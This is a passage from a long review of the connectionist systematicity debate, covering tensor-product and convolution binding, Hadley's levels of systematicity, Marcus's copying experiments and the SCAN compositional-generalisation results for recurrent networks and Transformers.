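*Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes the limited generalisation to the patterns chosen for the individual words rather than to the RAAM itself, and reports 100 per cent generalisation on Chalmers's original sentences. The result favours the RAAM, but it also means that the experimenter's choice of patterns made the difference between limited and perfect generalisation. In *Learning recursive distributed representations for holistic computation*, Chrisman points out another drawback of Chalmers's design. The RAAM learns its codes without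 regard to what the second network must do with them.

### Convolution and synchronous firing

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, which date from 1991, stay the same size without any training. Plate bound a filler to a role by circular convolution, which folds the table of products back into a list as long as the original vectors. For vectors of three numbers, the result is

z₀ = f₀r₀ + f₁r₂ + f₂r₁,
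z₁ = f₀r₁ + f₁r₀ + f₂r₂,
z₂ = f₀r₂ + f₁r₁ + f₂r₀.

If r is (0, 1, 0), then z is (f₂, f₀, f₁), which is the filler with each number moved along one place and the last moved to the front. If r is (0, 0, 1), the numbers move two places. One could therefore store "John loves Mary" as John's vector moved one place plus Mary's moved two. Moving the sum back one place gives John's vector plus a shifted version of Mary's. If the vectors are long and random, the shifted version resembles no one's vector and acts as noise. A separate "clean-up" memory compares the result with every vector it stores and picks the closest, which is John's. Plate's role vectors were random, so binding mixed many such shifts, which made unbinding noisier but relied on the same principle.

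Nested structures stay the same length too, though the noise increases with the number of bindings. Steedman reports that Jane Neumann trained networks in 2001 to apply rules of logic to structures in this form, including the rule that infers Q from "P, and if P then Q". A practical reasoning system would also have to find suitable premises and search for a proof, and Steedman doubts that it helps to think of those steps in neural terms.

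Binding by synchronous firing uses timing, instead of extra units, to represent which filler belongs to which role. Units fire in a repeating cycle, and a filler fires at the same moment as its role. For "John loves Mary", the units for John and the lover role fire together, and those for Mary and the loved role fire together a little later in the cycle. "Mary loves John" uses the same four units in different pairs.

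Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde built a reasoning system on this idea in 1993. To encode the rule that a person who is given a thing owns it, the system connects the "recipient" unit to the "owner" unit, and the "thing given" unit to the "thing owned" unit. Each unit passes on its timing, so if the unit for a particular person fires in step with "recipient", it also fires in step with "owner". The same two connections work for any person and any thing, as a rule with variables would.

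The method can keep track of only a few people or things at once. If a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds and two moments must be 5 milliseconds apart to count as different, the limit is five. The network also mixes up two facts about the same relation. If John loves Mary and Mary loves Sally, the "lover" unit fires with both John and Mary, and the "loved" unit fires with both Mary and Sally. The same pattern would occur if John loved Sally and Mary loved herself. Shastri and Ajjanagadde dealt with this by giving the network several copies of each relation.

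### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Aydede's *Language of Thought*, 1997). To token an expression is to produce an instance of it. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John". But the network's table for that sentence has the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1), and neither John's (1, 2) nor Mary's (3, 1) is among its rows or columns.

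They argued that this prevents tensor products from explaining systematicity as classical expressions do. Mental processes would have to respond to the parts of a representation, but those parts are not there, so only the activity of the binding units can cause anything. They also objected that there is no unique way to divide a vector into parts, since countless other pairs of tables add up to the same four numbers.

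Guarini (1996) answers in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that classical systems face the same difficulty. Nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" prevents a machine from dividing it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". The machine divides it correctly because its designers made it treat spaces as boundaries, and designers can likewise build a network that divides its vectors by role.

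The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought that Fodor and McLaughlin had mistaken one way of combining parts for the only way. Classical systems concatenate, placing the parts side by side in the whole. Van Gelder argued that a representation that doesn't contain its parts can still be compositional if there are reliable procedures for building it from them and for recovering them from it.

Smolensky's mathematics shows how a process can depend on parts that are not separately present. Take each row (a, b) of the table for "John loves Mary" and replace it with

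(0.96a + 0.28b, 0.28a − 0.96b).

The result is (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), the table for "Mary loves John". The same formula swaps the lover and the loved for any two people without ever recovering either one from the table. Smolensky worked out similar operations for taking trees apart and putting them together.

Each unit in the network only multiplies and adds, and Smolensky accepted that these operations alone cause the output. In his view, the description in terms of fillers and roles explains why the output is correct.

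Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that they knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity without classical machinery. Fodor still rejected Smolensky's account in his 1997 paper *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, subtitled "Why Smolensky's solution still doesn't work".

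Aydede thinks both sides attached too much importance to concatenation. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a classical system does not mention it, and how a system physically realises the structure of its representations is a question of implementation. Aydede concludes that if tensor products do everything Smolensky hoped, they are a new and interesting kind of classical system. On this reading, much of the disagreement was about what to call a mechanism that both sides could accept. Whether such a mechanism could arise without a designer is a separate and harder question for Smolensky.

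### What the engineer supplied

Guarini points out that a tensor product network with vectors for Jack, Jill and loving, and for the three roles, can represent Jill loving Jack as easily as Jack loving Jill. But somebody has to provide the vectors and choose the roles. Smolensky says that in the simplest applications the modeller converts the symbols into vectors before training begins, so the network receives sentences whose structure a person has already worked out.

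The other designs also depended on what their designers supplied. Pollack's network learned its own codes, but from trees that were already built. Plate's needed a clean-up memory that already held the right vectors, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde wired in their rules by hand. Even networks without explicit symbols could depend on careful work by their designers. O'Reilly and colleagues note that a successful model of reading English words aloud used input features its designers had tuned by hand, so they had solved part of the problem themselves.

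Smolensky defended this division of labour. He did not think the learning methods of 1990 were powerful enough for networks to discover how to represent sentences, and he wanted to study what networks could do with such representations in the meantime.

Phillips tried to make more of the tensor scheme learned. He identified three sets of vectors that such a scheme needs: one for the fillers, one for the roles, and one for retrieving the fillers. His network learned all three by backpropagation. It read three-word sentences one word at a time, using five nouns and three verbs, and then answered a question such as "Who is loved?". Each run used 20 training sequences and 100 test sequences.

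Phillips tested the network on nouns in positions they had never occupied in training. When no noun had appeared as both the one acting and the one acted upon, the network still answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly. When at least three of the five nouns had appeared in both positions, it answered all of them correctly. The role vectors started far from orthogonal, and training gradually separated them.

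The multiplications for binding and unbinding were still built into the design, so the network learned which vectors to use but not how to combine them. It also generalised to nouns in the verb position, which led Phillips to suggest that it was too systematic.

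## How far the trained networks of the 1990s generalised

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, asked how far a network's abilities extend beyond the sentences in its training set. This was easier to test than Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why minds are systematic, which no experiment on a single network could answer. Several connectionists had offered networks that handled new sentences as counterexamples to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Hadley pointed out that some new sentences differ from the training sentences much more than others do.

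### Hadley's three levels

Hadley graded systematicity by where the words of a test sentence had appeared in training. The table follows the word "Tom".

| Level | A training sentence | A test sentence | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Jane saw Tom | Mary saw Tom | The combination of Mary and Tom |
| Quasi | Jane saw Tom | Bob knows that Mary saw Tom | "Tom" inside an embedded sentence |
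| Strong | Tom saw Jane | Jane saw Tom | "Tom" as an object |

A weakly systematic network handles new sentences after training on sentences in which every word appears in every position the grammar allows. A quasi-systematic network can also handle a sentence inside another sentence, but only if each word of the inner sentence has already filled the same position in a simple sentence. A strongly systematic network handles words in positions they never occupied in training, as in the last row of the table, where "Tom" had previously appeared only as a subject. Hadley at first required this only for simple sentences, and added embedded ones in a 1993 version.

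Hadley argued that people reach the strong level early. Shortly before they start to combine words, children learn many nouns from games of "What's that?", and they understand sentences containing a new noun within minutes of learning it. A slightly older child at a zoo who is told "this is an otter" might soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, without ever having heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

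The zoo visit is an invented example, but Marcus (1998) cites an actual experiment in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*. The psychologists Tomasello and Olguin found that children under 23 months could use a made-up noun as an object after hearing it only as a subject.

The best-known networks looked less impressive by this standard. In 1990 Mark St. John and James McClelland trained a network to work out from a sentence who did what to whom. One test used ten nouns and ten verbs, with each verb either active or passive, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and interpreted 97 per cent of the other 250 correctly.

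Hadley observed that each noun comes first in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The network would never have seen a noun in that position during training only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences, whereas a random choice would put about 25 of them there. St. John and McClelland did not say that they chose the sentences for this test at random, but they did so for a similar test. If they also did so here, every word had almost certainly appeared in every position during training, and the test could establish only weak systematicity. Hadley also doubted that the network learned as people do, since it needed over 300,000 training steps before it began to master the passive.

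The other network Hadley examined was Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and is trained to predict the next word. After each word, the network copies the activity of its hidden layer, the units between input and output, to a set of context units. These feed the activity back in with the following word, so a prediction can depend on earlier words. Elman trained the network on 10,000 simple sentences and then on mixtures with a growing share of sentences containing relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs". It often predicted suitable continuations.

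Elman's language had only 10 nouns and 12 verbs. Even if every verb could occur with or without an object, there would be only 10 × 12 × 10 + 10 × 12 = 1,320 simple sentences. Hadley concluded that the first 10,000 sentences probably contained every word in every position. Elman's task also involved no meanings, so it could not test whether the network understood anything.

### Attempts at the strong level

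By 1994 Hadley had examined six networks and judged that probably none was strongly systematic. Others soon claimed to have built one that was.

Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, replaced Hadley's three levels with six, numbered by what is new in the test:

- 0: nothing
- 1: the sentence, but not the position of any word in it
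- 2: the position of a word
- 3: a word that appeared nowhere in training
- 4: the depth of nesting
- 5: both a word and the depth of nesting

Their network converted logical formulas from the form "p → q" ("if p then q") to the form "~p ∨ q" ("not p, or q"), and back. The first part could be p, q, r or s. The second could be any of these four symbols, or one of the 32 formulas that join two of them with → or ∨. This gives 4 × 36 × 2 = 288 conversions, of which 126 do not involve s. After training on those 126, the network got the other 162 right in each of five runs, which put it at level 3. In another experiment, s appeared in training but never to the left of a connective, and the network again made no mistakes. This met Hadley's definition of strong systematicity.

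The code for s came from a separate network, which had learned a code for each of the other symbols, along with the information that p, q and r are propositions. Niklasson and van Gelder gave this network a new input pattern labelled "proposition" and used the resulting code for s. They argued that nobody could use a new word like "zork" properly without knowing whether it was a noun or a verb. This is reasonable, but it means s was similar to the familiar symbols from the start. When they analysed a smaller version of the network trained on the formulas, the formulas containing s lay between the familiar ones in the space of hidden-layer activity.

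In *Connectionism and Systematicity*, Phillips (1994) had rejected one of his own earlier results for a similar reason. The words in that experiment had overlapping codes, so the network might have succeeded by using the resemblance between words rather than the structure of the sentence.

In *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*, Hadley and Hayward (1995) built a network to assign the right meaning to each sentence. Their language had twelve names, eight verbs and the word "who", which allowed sentences like "Jane sees Bill who likes Mary". Eight of the twelve names appeared in training only as subjects or only as objects. The network trained on about 1,000 sentences, none of which had a relative clause inside another. The test had 6,006 sentences, about 2,000 of them with a name in a new position and some with three nested relative clauses. Hadley and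 Hayward repeated the experiment with 100 different training sets, and the network interpreted every test sentence correctly each time.

Hadley and Hayward's network has a unit for each person and a unit for each role, and its designers placed a binding unit between every person and every role that a person can fill. Training strengthens connections between units that are active together, a method called Hebbian learning. The network learns which word names which person, and that in a simple sentence the agent comes first, then the action, then the one acted upon. Neither lesson depends on where in a sentence a particular name appeared. Once the network has linked "Mary" to Mary, it can put her in any role, because the binding unit is already there. Hadley and Hayward saw this as combining connectionist learning with the classical idea that activating a complex meaning also activates its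 parts, and did not present it as a refutation of Fodor and Pylyshyn.

They also noted that Phillips's tensor network, which had answered questions about nouns in new positions, could not process embedded sentences and so did not fully meet Hadley's definition.

### Why ordinary networks fall short

Phillips tried to prove that the usual networks could not be strongly systematic. Suppose that a recurrent network has read either the pair (x, y) or the pair (y, x), and must now answer "Which came first?" or "Which came second?" A hidden unit adds the signal from the question to the signal from the network's memory of the pair, and switches on if the total is above zero. Call the question signals q₁ and q₂, and the memory signals m for (x, y) and n for (y, x). A single unit that was on exactly when the answer is x would need

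q₁ + m > 0 and q₂ + m < 0,
q₁ + n < 0 and q₂ + n > 0.

The first line implies that q₁ is larger than q₂, and the second implies the opposite, so no single unit can satisfy both. The network therefore needs one hidden unit to detect x in first place and another to detect it in second place. If x never came second in training, then training has not set the second detector correctly.

The argument does not apply to networks that multiply the two signals, as tensor networks do. It also does not quite prove that success is impossible, since a detector that training leaves undetermined might still be right by chance.

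These results matter to psychology only if people generalise better than the networks did. Phillips and Halford's 1997 paper *Systematicity* drew on experiments that used nonsense materials, so that familiarity could not help. Four strings of letters, such as PEJ and BIP, stood for the corners of a square, and two shapes stood for horizontal and vertical moves. Participants, who were not told about the square, saw a string and a shape, guessed which string came next and then learned the answer. Once they had mastered all eight combinations, or after six rounds, they started again with new strings and shapes.

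By the fourth set, twelve participants averaged 2.00 errors in their first round of eight guesses. Someone who had noticed only simple regularities, such as that a string never leads to itself, would make 3.34 on average. Even someone who had worked out the whole pattern would have to guess at first, because the strings were new.

Phillips and Halford then gave a feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, an easier version of the task. After it had learned one set, they erased only the three connections from a single input string and retrained it on seven of the eight combinations. It got the eighth right in two runs out of ten, no better than guessing. In the four runs when it learned all seven training combinations, it always got the eighth wrong. They argued, without simulating one, that a recurrent network's additional connections would leave the answer even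 less determined.

A tensor network can store each move as a triple of start, shape and end, and recover any of the three from the other two. Phillips and Halford showed on paper how this would solve the puzzle once each string had been matched to a corner. They accepted that such a network could be seen as implementing a classical system.

However, people do not always reason from structure alone. Phillips and Halford acknowledged evidence from van Gelder and Niklasson that most people can infer "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q" when the premises concern a familiar subject, but do much worse when the premises are abstract.

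### Copying binary numbers

In Marcus's best-known example, 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and the task is to say what goes with 1111. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus says that the people he asked answered 1111. But every example ends in 0, so 1110 would fit the examples just as well.

Marcus gave a larger version of this problem to a feedforward network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. The network learned to copy all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers when he trained it on all of them. But when he trained it only on the even numbers, which end in 0, it copied the first nine digits of odd numbers correctly and gave 0 as the last. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or the number of hidden layers made no difference.

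The reason lies in how backpropagation changes a weight. For a connection from a hidden unit to an output unit,

change in weight = η × δ × a, where δ = (t − y) × y × (1 − y).

Here a is the activity of the hidden unit, y is the activity of the output unit, t is the correct output and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. For the last digit of an even number, t is always 0, so

δ = −y² × (1 − y).

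Since y is between 0 and 1, δ is always negative. If y is 0.5, δ is −0.125, and with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from a hidden unit with activity 0.8 falls by 0.01. Hidden activities are also between 0 and 1, so every weight leading to the last output unit falls on every training example. The unit's bias, a constant added to its input, falls too. Once the weights and bias are all negative, no pattern of hidden activity can switch the unit on.

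The other nine output units have learned to copy their digits, but this doesn't help the last one, because its update rule contains neither their outputs nor their correct answers. Marcus calls this output independence.

The input has a matching problem. A connection from an input unit changes in proportion to that unit's activity, and the last input unit was 0 throughout training, so its connections kept their random starting weights. When an odd number switches the unit on after training, it only disturbs the hidden layer at random. Phillips had made a related point about networks with a separate output unit for, say, John as subject. If John is never a subject in training, that unit is trained only on cases in which it should be off.

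Marcus accepted that the network's answer was a reasonable induction, since the last digit had been 0 in every example, but he objected that people draw a different one. He described the problem in terms of a training space, which contains every input made up of feature values that occurred in training. A number ending in 1 lies outside this space if all the training numbers ended in 0. Marcus thought that ordinary networks could often generalise inside the space but could not extend a rule like copying beyond it.

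The same thing happens with words if each word has its own unit, as in Elman's network. Marcus trained such a network on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People tend to complete this with "blicket", but the network predicted other words, or no word strongly. Also training it on "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not help. That training made "blicket" a familiar word in a new position, as in Hadley's tests of strong systematicity.

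A further experiment by Marcus is less convincing. He trained a network on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan. Given the new fragment "John blickets", it predicted "Mary" and "Susan" about equally, as a person might. But after further training on "John blickets Susan", its prediction of "Mary" weakened. Marcus objected that hearing "John blickets Susan" should not make "John blickets Mary" seem less grammatical. But Elman interpreted the outputs as probabilities, and a word that never follows "John blickets" in training should become less probable.

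### The infant experiments

Adults who copy 1111 have had years of schooling. *Relations between Variables* describes an experiment in which Marcus and three colleagues played syllables to seven-month-old infants to find out how early this kind of generalisation begins. For two minutes, some infants heard sequences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga", and others heard the pattern ABB. The test sequences used only new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Infants looked longer towards the loudspeaker when the pattern differed from the one they had heard. Infants also distinguished AAB from ABB, so they were not merely noticing immediate repetition.

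The test syllables were new, so the infants could not have learned which ones tend to follow which. Marcus concluded that infants can learn rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". Some connectionists replied that infants' hearing might already detect whether a syllable matches the one before it. "Same, then different" would then be a familiar sequence even with new syllables, and a network that learned only statistics could recognise it.

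The finding is now in doubt. FORRT's *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Geambașu and colleagues in 2022. The replication followed the original closely and took place at several centres, but the infants looked at both kinds of sequence for equally long. Marcus's case against the networks does not depend on the infant study, because the networks also fail at things that adults and older children plainly do.

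### Input coding, shared weights and prior training

One reply to Marcus was that he had chosen the wrong way to represent the input. If each word is a pattern over many units, a new word may consist entirely of familiar features and so fall inside the training space. Marcus answered that some new items will always have new features, and that overlapping patterns also cause a problem when a network must give two answers at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 represent Arthur, 3 and 4 Victoria, 1 and 3 Penny, and 2 and 4 Mike. A network asked for Penny's children should answer "Arthur and Victoria", but that answer activates all four units, as would "Penny and Mike", so the output can't distinguish the two pairs.

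A different coding solves the copying problem. If a single input unit represents each number by its level of activity, and a connection of weight 1 links it to a single output unit, the network copies every number, odd or even. *Relations between Variables* argues that such a network implements a rule with variables rather than providing an alternative to one, because the input unit is a variable, its activity is the variable's value, and the connection is an instruction to copy.

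Marcus gave the same answer to proposals for sharing weights. One of his critics suggested a network that moves along the number and copies one digit at a time through the same connection, so that what it learns about the first digit also applies to the last. Phillips had also suggested tying weights together, so that a change to one changes the other, although he thought this would help a network store sentences but not answer questions about them. Marcus agreed that the critic's network would work, but said that it merely implemented the program "repeat for each bit: copy it". He also regarded Niklasson and van Gelder's network as an implementation of a symbolic model.

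Whether that counts against the moving network depends on its purpose. Marcus was arguing with psychologists who hoped to do without symbols, and for them a network that implemented a symbolic rule would have been a failure. An engineer who wanted a network to copy odd numbers could share the weights.

The remaining reply was that people bring a lifetime of experience to these problems, while the networks started with none. Marcus therefore trained a network to copy all the ten-digit numbers, odd ones included, before teaching it to reverse the even ones. It still could not reverse the odd ones. In a similar experiment, a network that had learned to invert all sixteen four-digit numbers (changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0) learned to copy the even ones but failed to copy 1111. People who learn that WXH becomes HXW can easily turn SOC into COS or even reverse a row of unfamiliar squiggles.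 But each of these networks had practised only one other task, while most people have reversed many kinds of things before they see WXH.

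## The SCAN experiments of 2018

By 2016 the best machine translation systems were recurrent networks, developed from the one Elman had trained to predict the next word. Most sentences occur only once even in a very large collection of text, so almost every sentence a translation system receives is new to it. Networks that translated well were clearly generalising. But they needed huge training sets, which made some researchers suspect that they lacked whatever lets a person who has just learned the verb "dax" immediately understand "dax twice".

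In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) tested this suspicion with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each corresponding to exactly one sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words, and the six actions are WALK, RUN, JUMP, LOOK, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

SCAN's grammar is small enough to count by hand. It has 34 basic phrases, such as "jump", "jump left", "jump opposite left" and "turn around right". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 phrases. A command is either one of these or two of them joined by "and" or "after":

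102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910.

The command "jump opposite left after walk twice" works out as follows.

| Part of the command | What the new word does | Actions so far |
|---|---|---|
| walk | Names an action | WALK |
| walk twice | Repeats it | WALK WALK |
| jump | Names an action | JUMP |
| jump opposite left | Puts two left turns before it | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left after walk twice | Moves the second half to the front | WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP |

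"Around" adds the most actions to a command. "Jump around left" means turning left and then jumping, with the pair of actions done four times. The rules have no exceptions, so anyone who has learned what each word does can carry out every command.

### Sequence-to-sequence networks

Lake and Baroni used the design that had succeeded in translation, the sequence-to-sequence network, which consists of two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the command one word at a time and updates its hidden state h, a list of numbers, after each word w. The decoder starts from the encoder's last state and produces one action a at a time, with its previous action as part of its input:

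encoder: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, wₜ)
decoder: gₜ = k(gₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where g₀ is the encoder's last state.

Each decoder state g determines the next action, until the decoder produces an end marker. Backpropagation trains both networks together.

Most of the networks had gates, which are trained to control how much of the old state is kept at each step. This helps the network retain information for longer. The two common gated designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Some networks also had attention, which gives the decoder a weighted average of all the encoder's states at every step. Lake and Baroni trained each of 180 variants five times. The best overall was an LSTM with two layers of 200 units and no attention.

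### The original results

Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. Vegner and colleagues later classified these splits by Hadley's levels, which depend on whether the test puts words in positions they never occupied in training. The accuracies below are for the best variant on each split.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
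| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% | Probably weak |
| Length | All 16,990 with up to 22 actions | All 3,920 with 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% | At least quasi |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% | Strong, but without nesting |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% | Strong, but without nesting |

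On the random split, the best overall network needed few training examples. It scored about 5 per cent after training on 1 per cent of the commands, 54 per cent after training on 2 per cent, and 93 per cent after training on 4 per cent. However, even the 2 per cent sample contained every phrase without "and" or "after" that the test required, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join phrases it had already seen.

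On the length split, accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. Some errors came from stopping too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced the decoder to continue to the correct length, the best variant's accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, but the best overall network's rose only from 13.8 to 23.6 per cent. That network also succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words. In training, the longest action sequences had always been paired with commands of that length, whereas "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions and has only four words.

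The most striking result was the difference between the "turn left" and "jump" splits. In both, the command on its own made up about a tenth of all training presentations. But in the "turn left" split, LTURN was also part of the correct output for commands like "walk left and jump left", so the decoder was often trained to produce it in the middle of a sequence. In the "jump" split, JUMP was correct only for the command "jump" and was a wrong output for every longer training command, much as 1 was always a wrong last digit in the training of Marcus's copying network.

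This suggests that Hadley's levels are too coarse for SCAN. The levels are based only on the positions of input words, so both splits fall in the same class, yet familiarity with the output changed accuracy by almost 90 percentage points.

Lake and Baroni also compared the encoder's final states for different commands, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The training command closest to "run" was "look", with a similarity of 0.73, while the closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice".

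Even where the network did well, its errors were odd. In a typical run on the "turn left" split, it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another instruction. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

A small translation experiment gave a similar result. Lake and Baroni added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with the French "je suis daxiste", to a set of English–French sentence pairs. The trained network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", but all eight when the adjective was "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

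Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could recombine pieces of commands much like those in training but could not extract systematic rules. They thought this might explain why the networks needed so much data. They conceded that one could read the failures as a reminder that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They replied that people who have learned the rules can cope with differences between the two, though they tested no people in this study.

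### Was "jump" a fair test?

A learner that has seen "jump" only on its own has no evidence that it combines with "twice". In *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), Baroni accepted that the network could reasonably have treated "jump" as a different kind of word. Lake and Baroni had anticipated this objection and added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy reached 38.3 per cent with 8 of these commands and 88.4 per cent with 32. The network learned to use "jump" only gradually, whereas a learner with a rule for "twice" would have needed hardly any examples.

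In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) avoided the problem by testing the network only on words it had seen often in training. Throughout SCAN, "right" works exactly as "left" does, so a network trained on "run right", "run left" and "run around left" has enough information to interpret "run around right". They used the same LSTM and left a different kind of phrase out of the training data in each experiment.

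| Phrases left out of training | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| "Jump around right" only | 98.4% |
| Any verb + "opposite right" | 47.6% |
| Any verb + "right" | 23.5% |
| Any verb + "around right" | 2.5% |

The network could extend "around right" from three verbs to a fourth, and one verb was nearly enough. When Loula and colleagues added "around right" commands with a single verb to the training data, accuracy on "jump around right" reached 70 per cent with 64 commands and peaked with 512. But the network could not combine "around" with "right" if it had never seen them together. It also failed on "run right" after training on longer phrases like "run opposite right", so length was not the only obstacle. The "around right" failure is better evidence against rule learning than the "jump" split, because no word in the test was new or rare.

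### Partial success without rules

*CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (Dessì and Baroni, 2019) tested a convolutional network instead of a recurrent one. A convolutional network processes a sentence through small windows that each cover a few neighbouring words. The one tested, which was designed for translation, scored 69.2 per cent on the "jump" split and 56.7 per cent on "around right". It scored almost nothing on the length split, because it had learned a separate code for each position and had none for positions beyond those in training.

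These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the experimenters compared about 2,500 settings on the test commands themselves and reported the best averages. The single setting that did best across the splits scored 60.7 and 53.3 per cent, still far above the LSTM.

Dessì and Baroni found that the errors behind the 69 per cent score were spread fairly evenly over all the command words, rather than concentrated in a few, as they would be if the network had learned "twice" but not "thrice". For example, the network carried out "jump left after walk" correctly, but left out the jump in "jump left after run". It had generalised a good deal without anything resembling a rule, and Dessì and Baroni suggested that the line between pattern matching and symbolic composition might be less sharp than the debate had assumed. Baroni added that language has many half-regular patterns, such as the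 irregular past tenses, which networks might help to explain.

### High scores from simple tricks

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued that a good SCAN score could also be weak evidence of systematic generalisation. To translate "jump thrice", a decoder has to keep count, but it doesn't need a record of which actions it has already produced. A network can therefore score well by moving along the command and translating it piece by piece.

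They tested this by cutting the connection that feeds the decoder its previous action. They also created a reversed task, NACS, in which the network receives the actions and must produce a command that would lead to them. Four left turns, for example, could come from "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so a decoder that has already written "turn opposite left" must take that into account to add "twice". The table gives their results for a GRU with attention.

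| | Random, SCAN | Random, NACS | "Turn left", SCAN | "Turn left", NACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | 100% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| Decoder without its previous action | 100% | 51.2% | 90.8% | 16.9% |

The handicapped network was better than the ordinary one at "turn left" on SCAN and much worse on NACS. A high score on SCAN is therefore weak evidence of a general ability. But the objection does not account for the low scores, and the handicap lowered accuracy on the original "jump" split from 12.5 to 0.7 per cent. On NACS, no network got more than 0.3 per cent of the "jump" commands right.

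### Later and better scores

The ordinary decoder's 12.5 per cent was ten times Lake and Baroni's best result. Bastings and colleagues had used attention and stopped training when accuracy on a reserved part of the training data was highest. With one longer "jump" command added, the same network reached 58.2 per cent. Their networks also correctly translated 70.8 per cent of the "daxy" sentences into French. Some of the original failure was therefore due to how the networks had been trained.

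Results for the Transformer, the attention-based design behind current language models, varied even more. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov, 2021) reported 97.6 per cent on "around right", while *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) had reported 53.3 per cent. The gap may be due to Chaabouni's team picking the settings that did best on the test, while Furrer's used settings chosen for another task. Both teams found that an unmodified Transformer got less than 4 per cent on "jump".

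Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) made the strongest case that researchers had underestimated standard networks, in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*. In the original split, "walk", "run" and "look" are the only verbs in the training set that behave as "jump" should. Patel's team added more, such as "swim" and "clap", without enlarging the training set, and still included "jump" only on its own. With enough verbs, both LSTMs and Transformers were nearly perfect on the original test. The vector for "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs, a similarity that had been missing in Lake and Baroni's network.

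The improvement largely disappeared when most of the added verbs appeared in only one or a few longer commands, and larger networks tended to do worse. In another experiment, Patel and colleagues trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. It generalised very poorly if the second round of training could change all its weights, but almost perfectly if only the word vectors and the output layer could change. The network had evidently learned something reusable about "twice" and "around", which ordinary training on three verbs then undid.

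### What solving SCAN shows

Several different methods have since solved "jump", including specialised architectures, meta-learning, networks that write programs, and pretraining on ordinary text. Some also solved the length split. These results refute any claim that neural networks cannot do the task, but they are much weaker evidence of a general ability to recombine parts, because methods that do well on one split often do poorly on another. In tests by Furrer and colleagues, T5-base, a pretrained Transformer, scored 99.5 per cent on "jump" but 33.2 per cent on "around right". A specialised network that scored 98.8 per cent on "jump" scored 2.0 per cent on a harder division of the same SCAN commands, below an ordinary LSTM with attention.

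Some methods are given much of what they would otherwise have to learn. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6 per cent accuracy on SCAN without training on any SCAN commands, but its network receives a specification of the grammar.

Whether progress on SCAN helps with real language seems to depend on the amount of training data. Chaabouni and colleagues modified a Transformer so that its score on "jump" rose from 3.4 to 43.0 per cent. The modified model was no better than the original at translating German into English, for which there was ample training text. With the much smaller collections for Nepali and Sinhala, its translation scores were 3.6 to 13.1 per cent higher than the original's. It also did better on a French version of the "jump" problem. Some nouns had appeared in training only with adjectives after them, as in "réponse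 spécifique", and the test required an adjective in front, as in "nouvelle réponse".

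## Other tests of recombination, 2017 to 2026

SCAN uses a very small language, and its designers chose by hand which combinations to leave out of training. Other tests use richer languages, measure how new a combination is, or add pictures and a world to act in.

### Five tests on one language

In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues argued that the dispute over compositional networks arose partly because researchers meant different things by "compositional". They identified five of these meanings and built a test for each.

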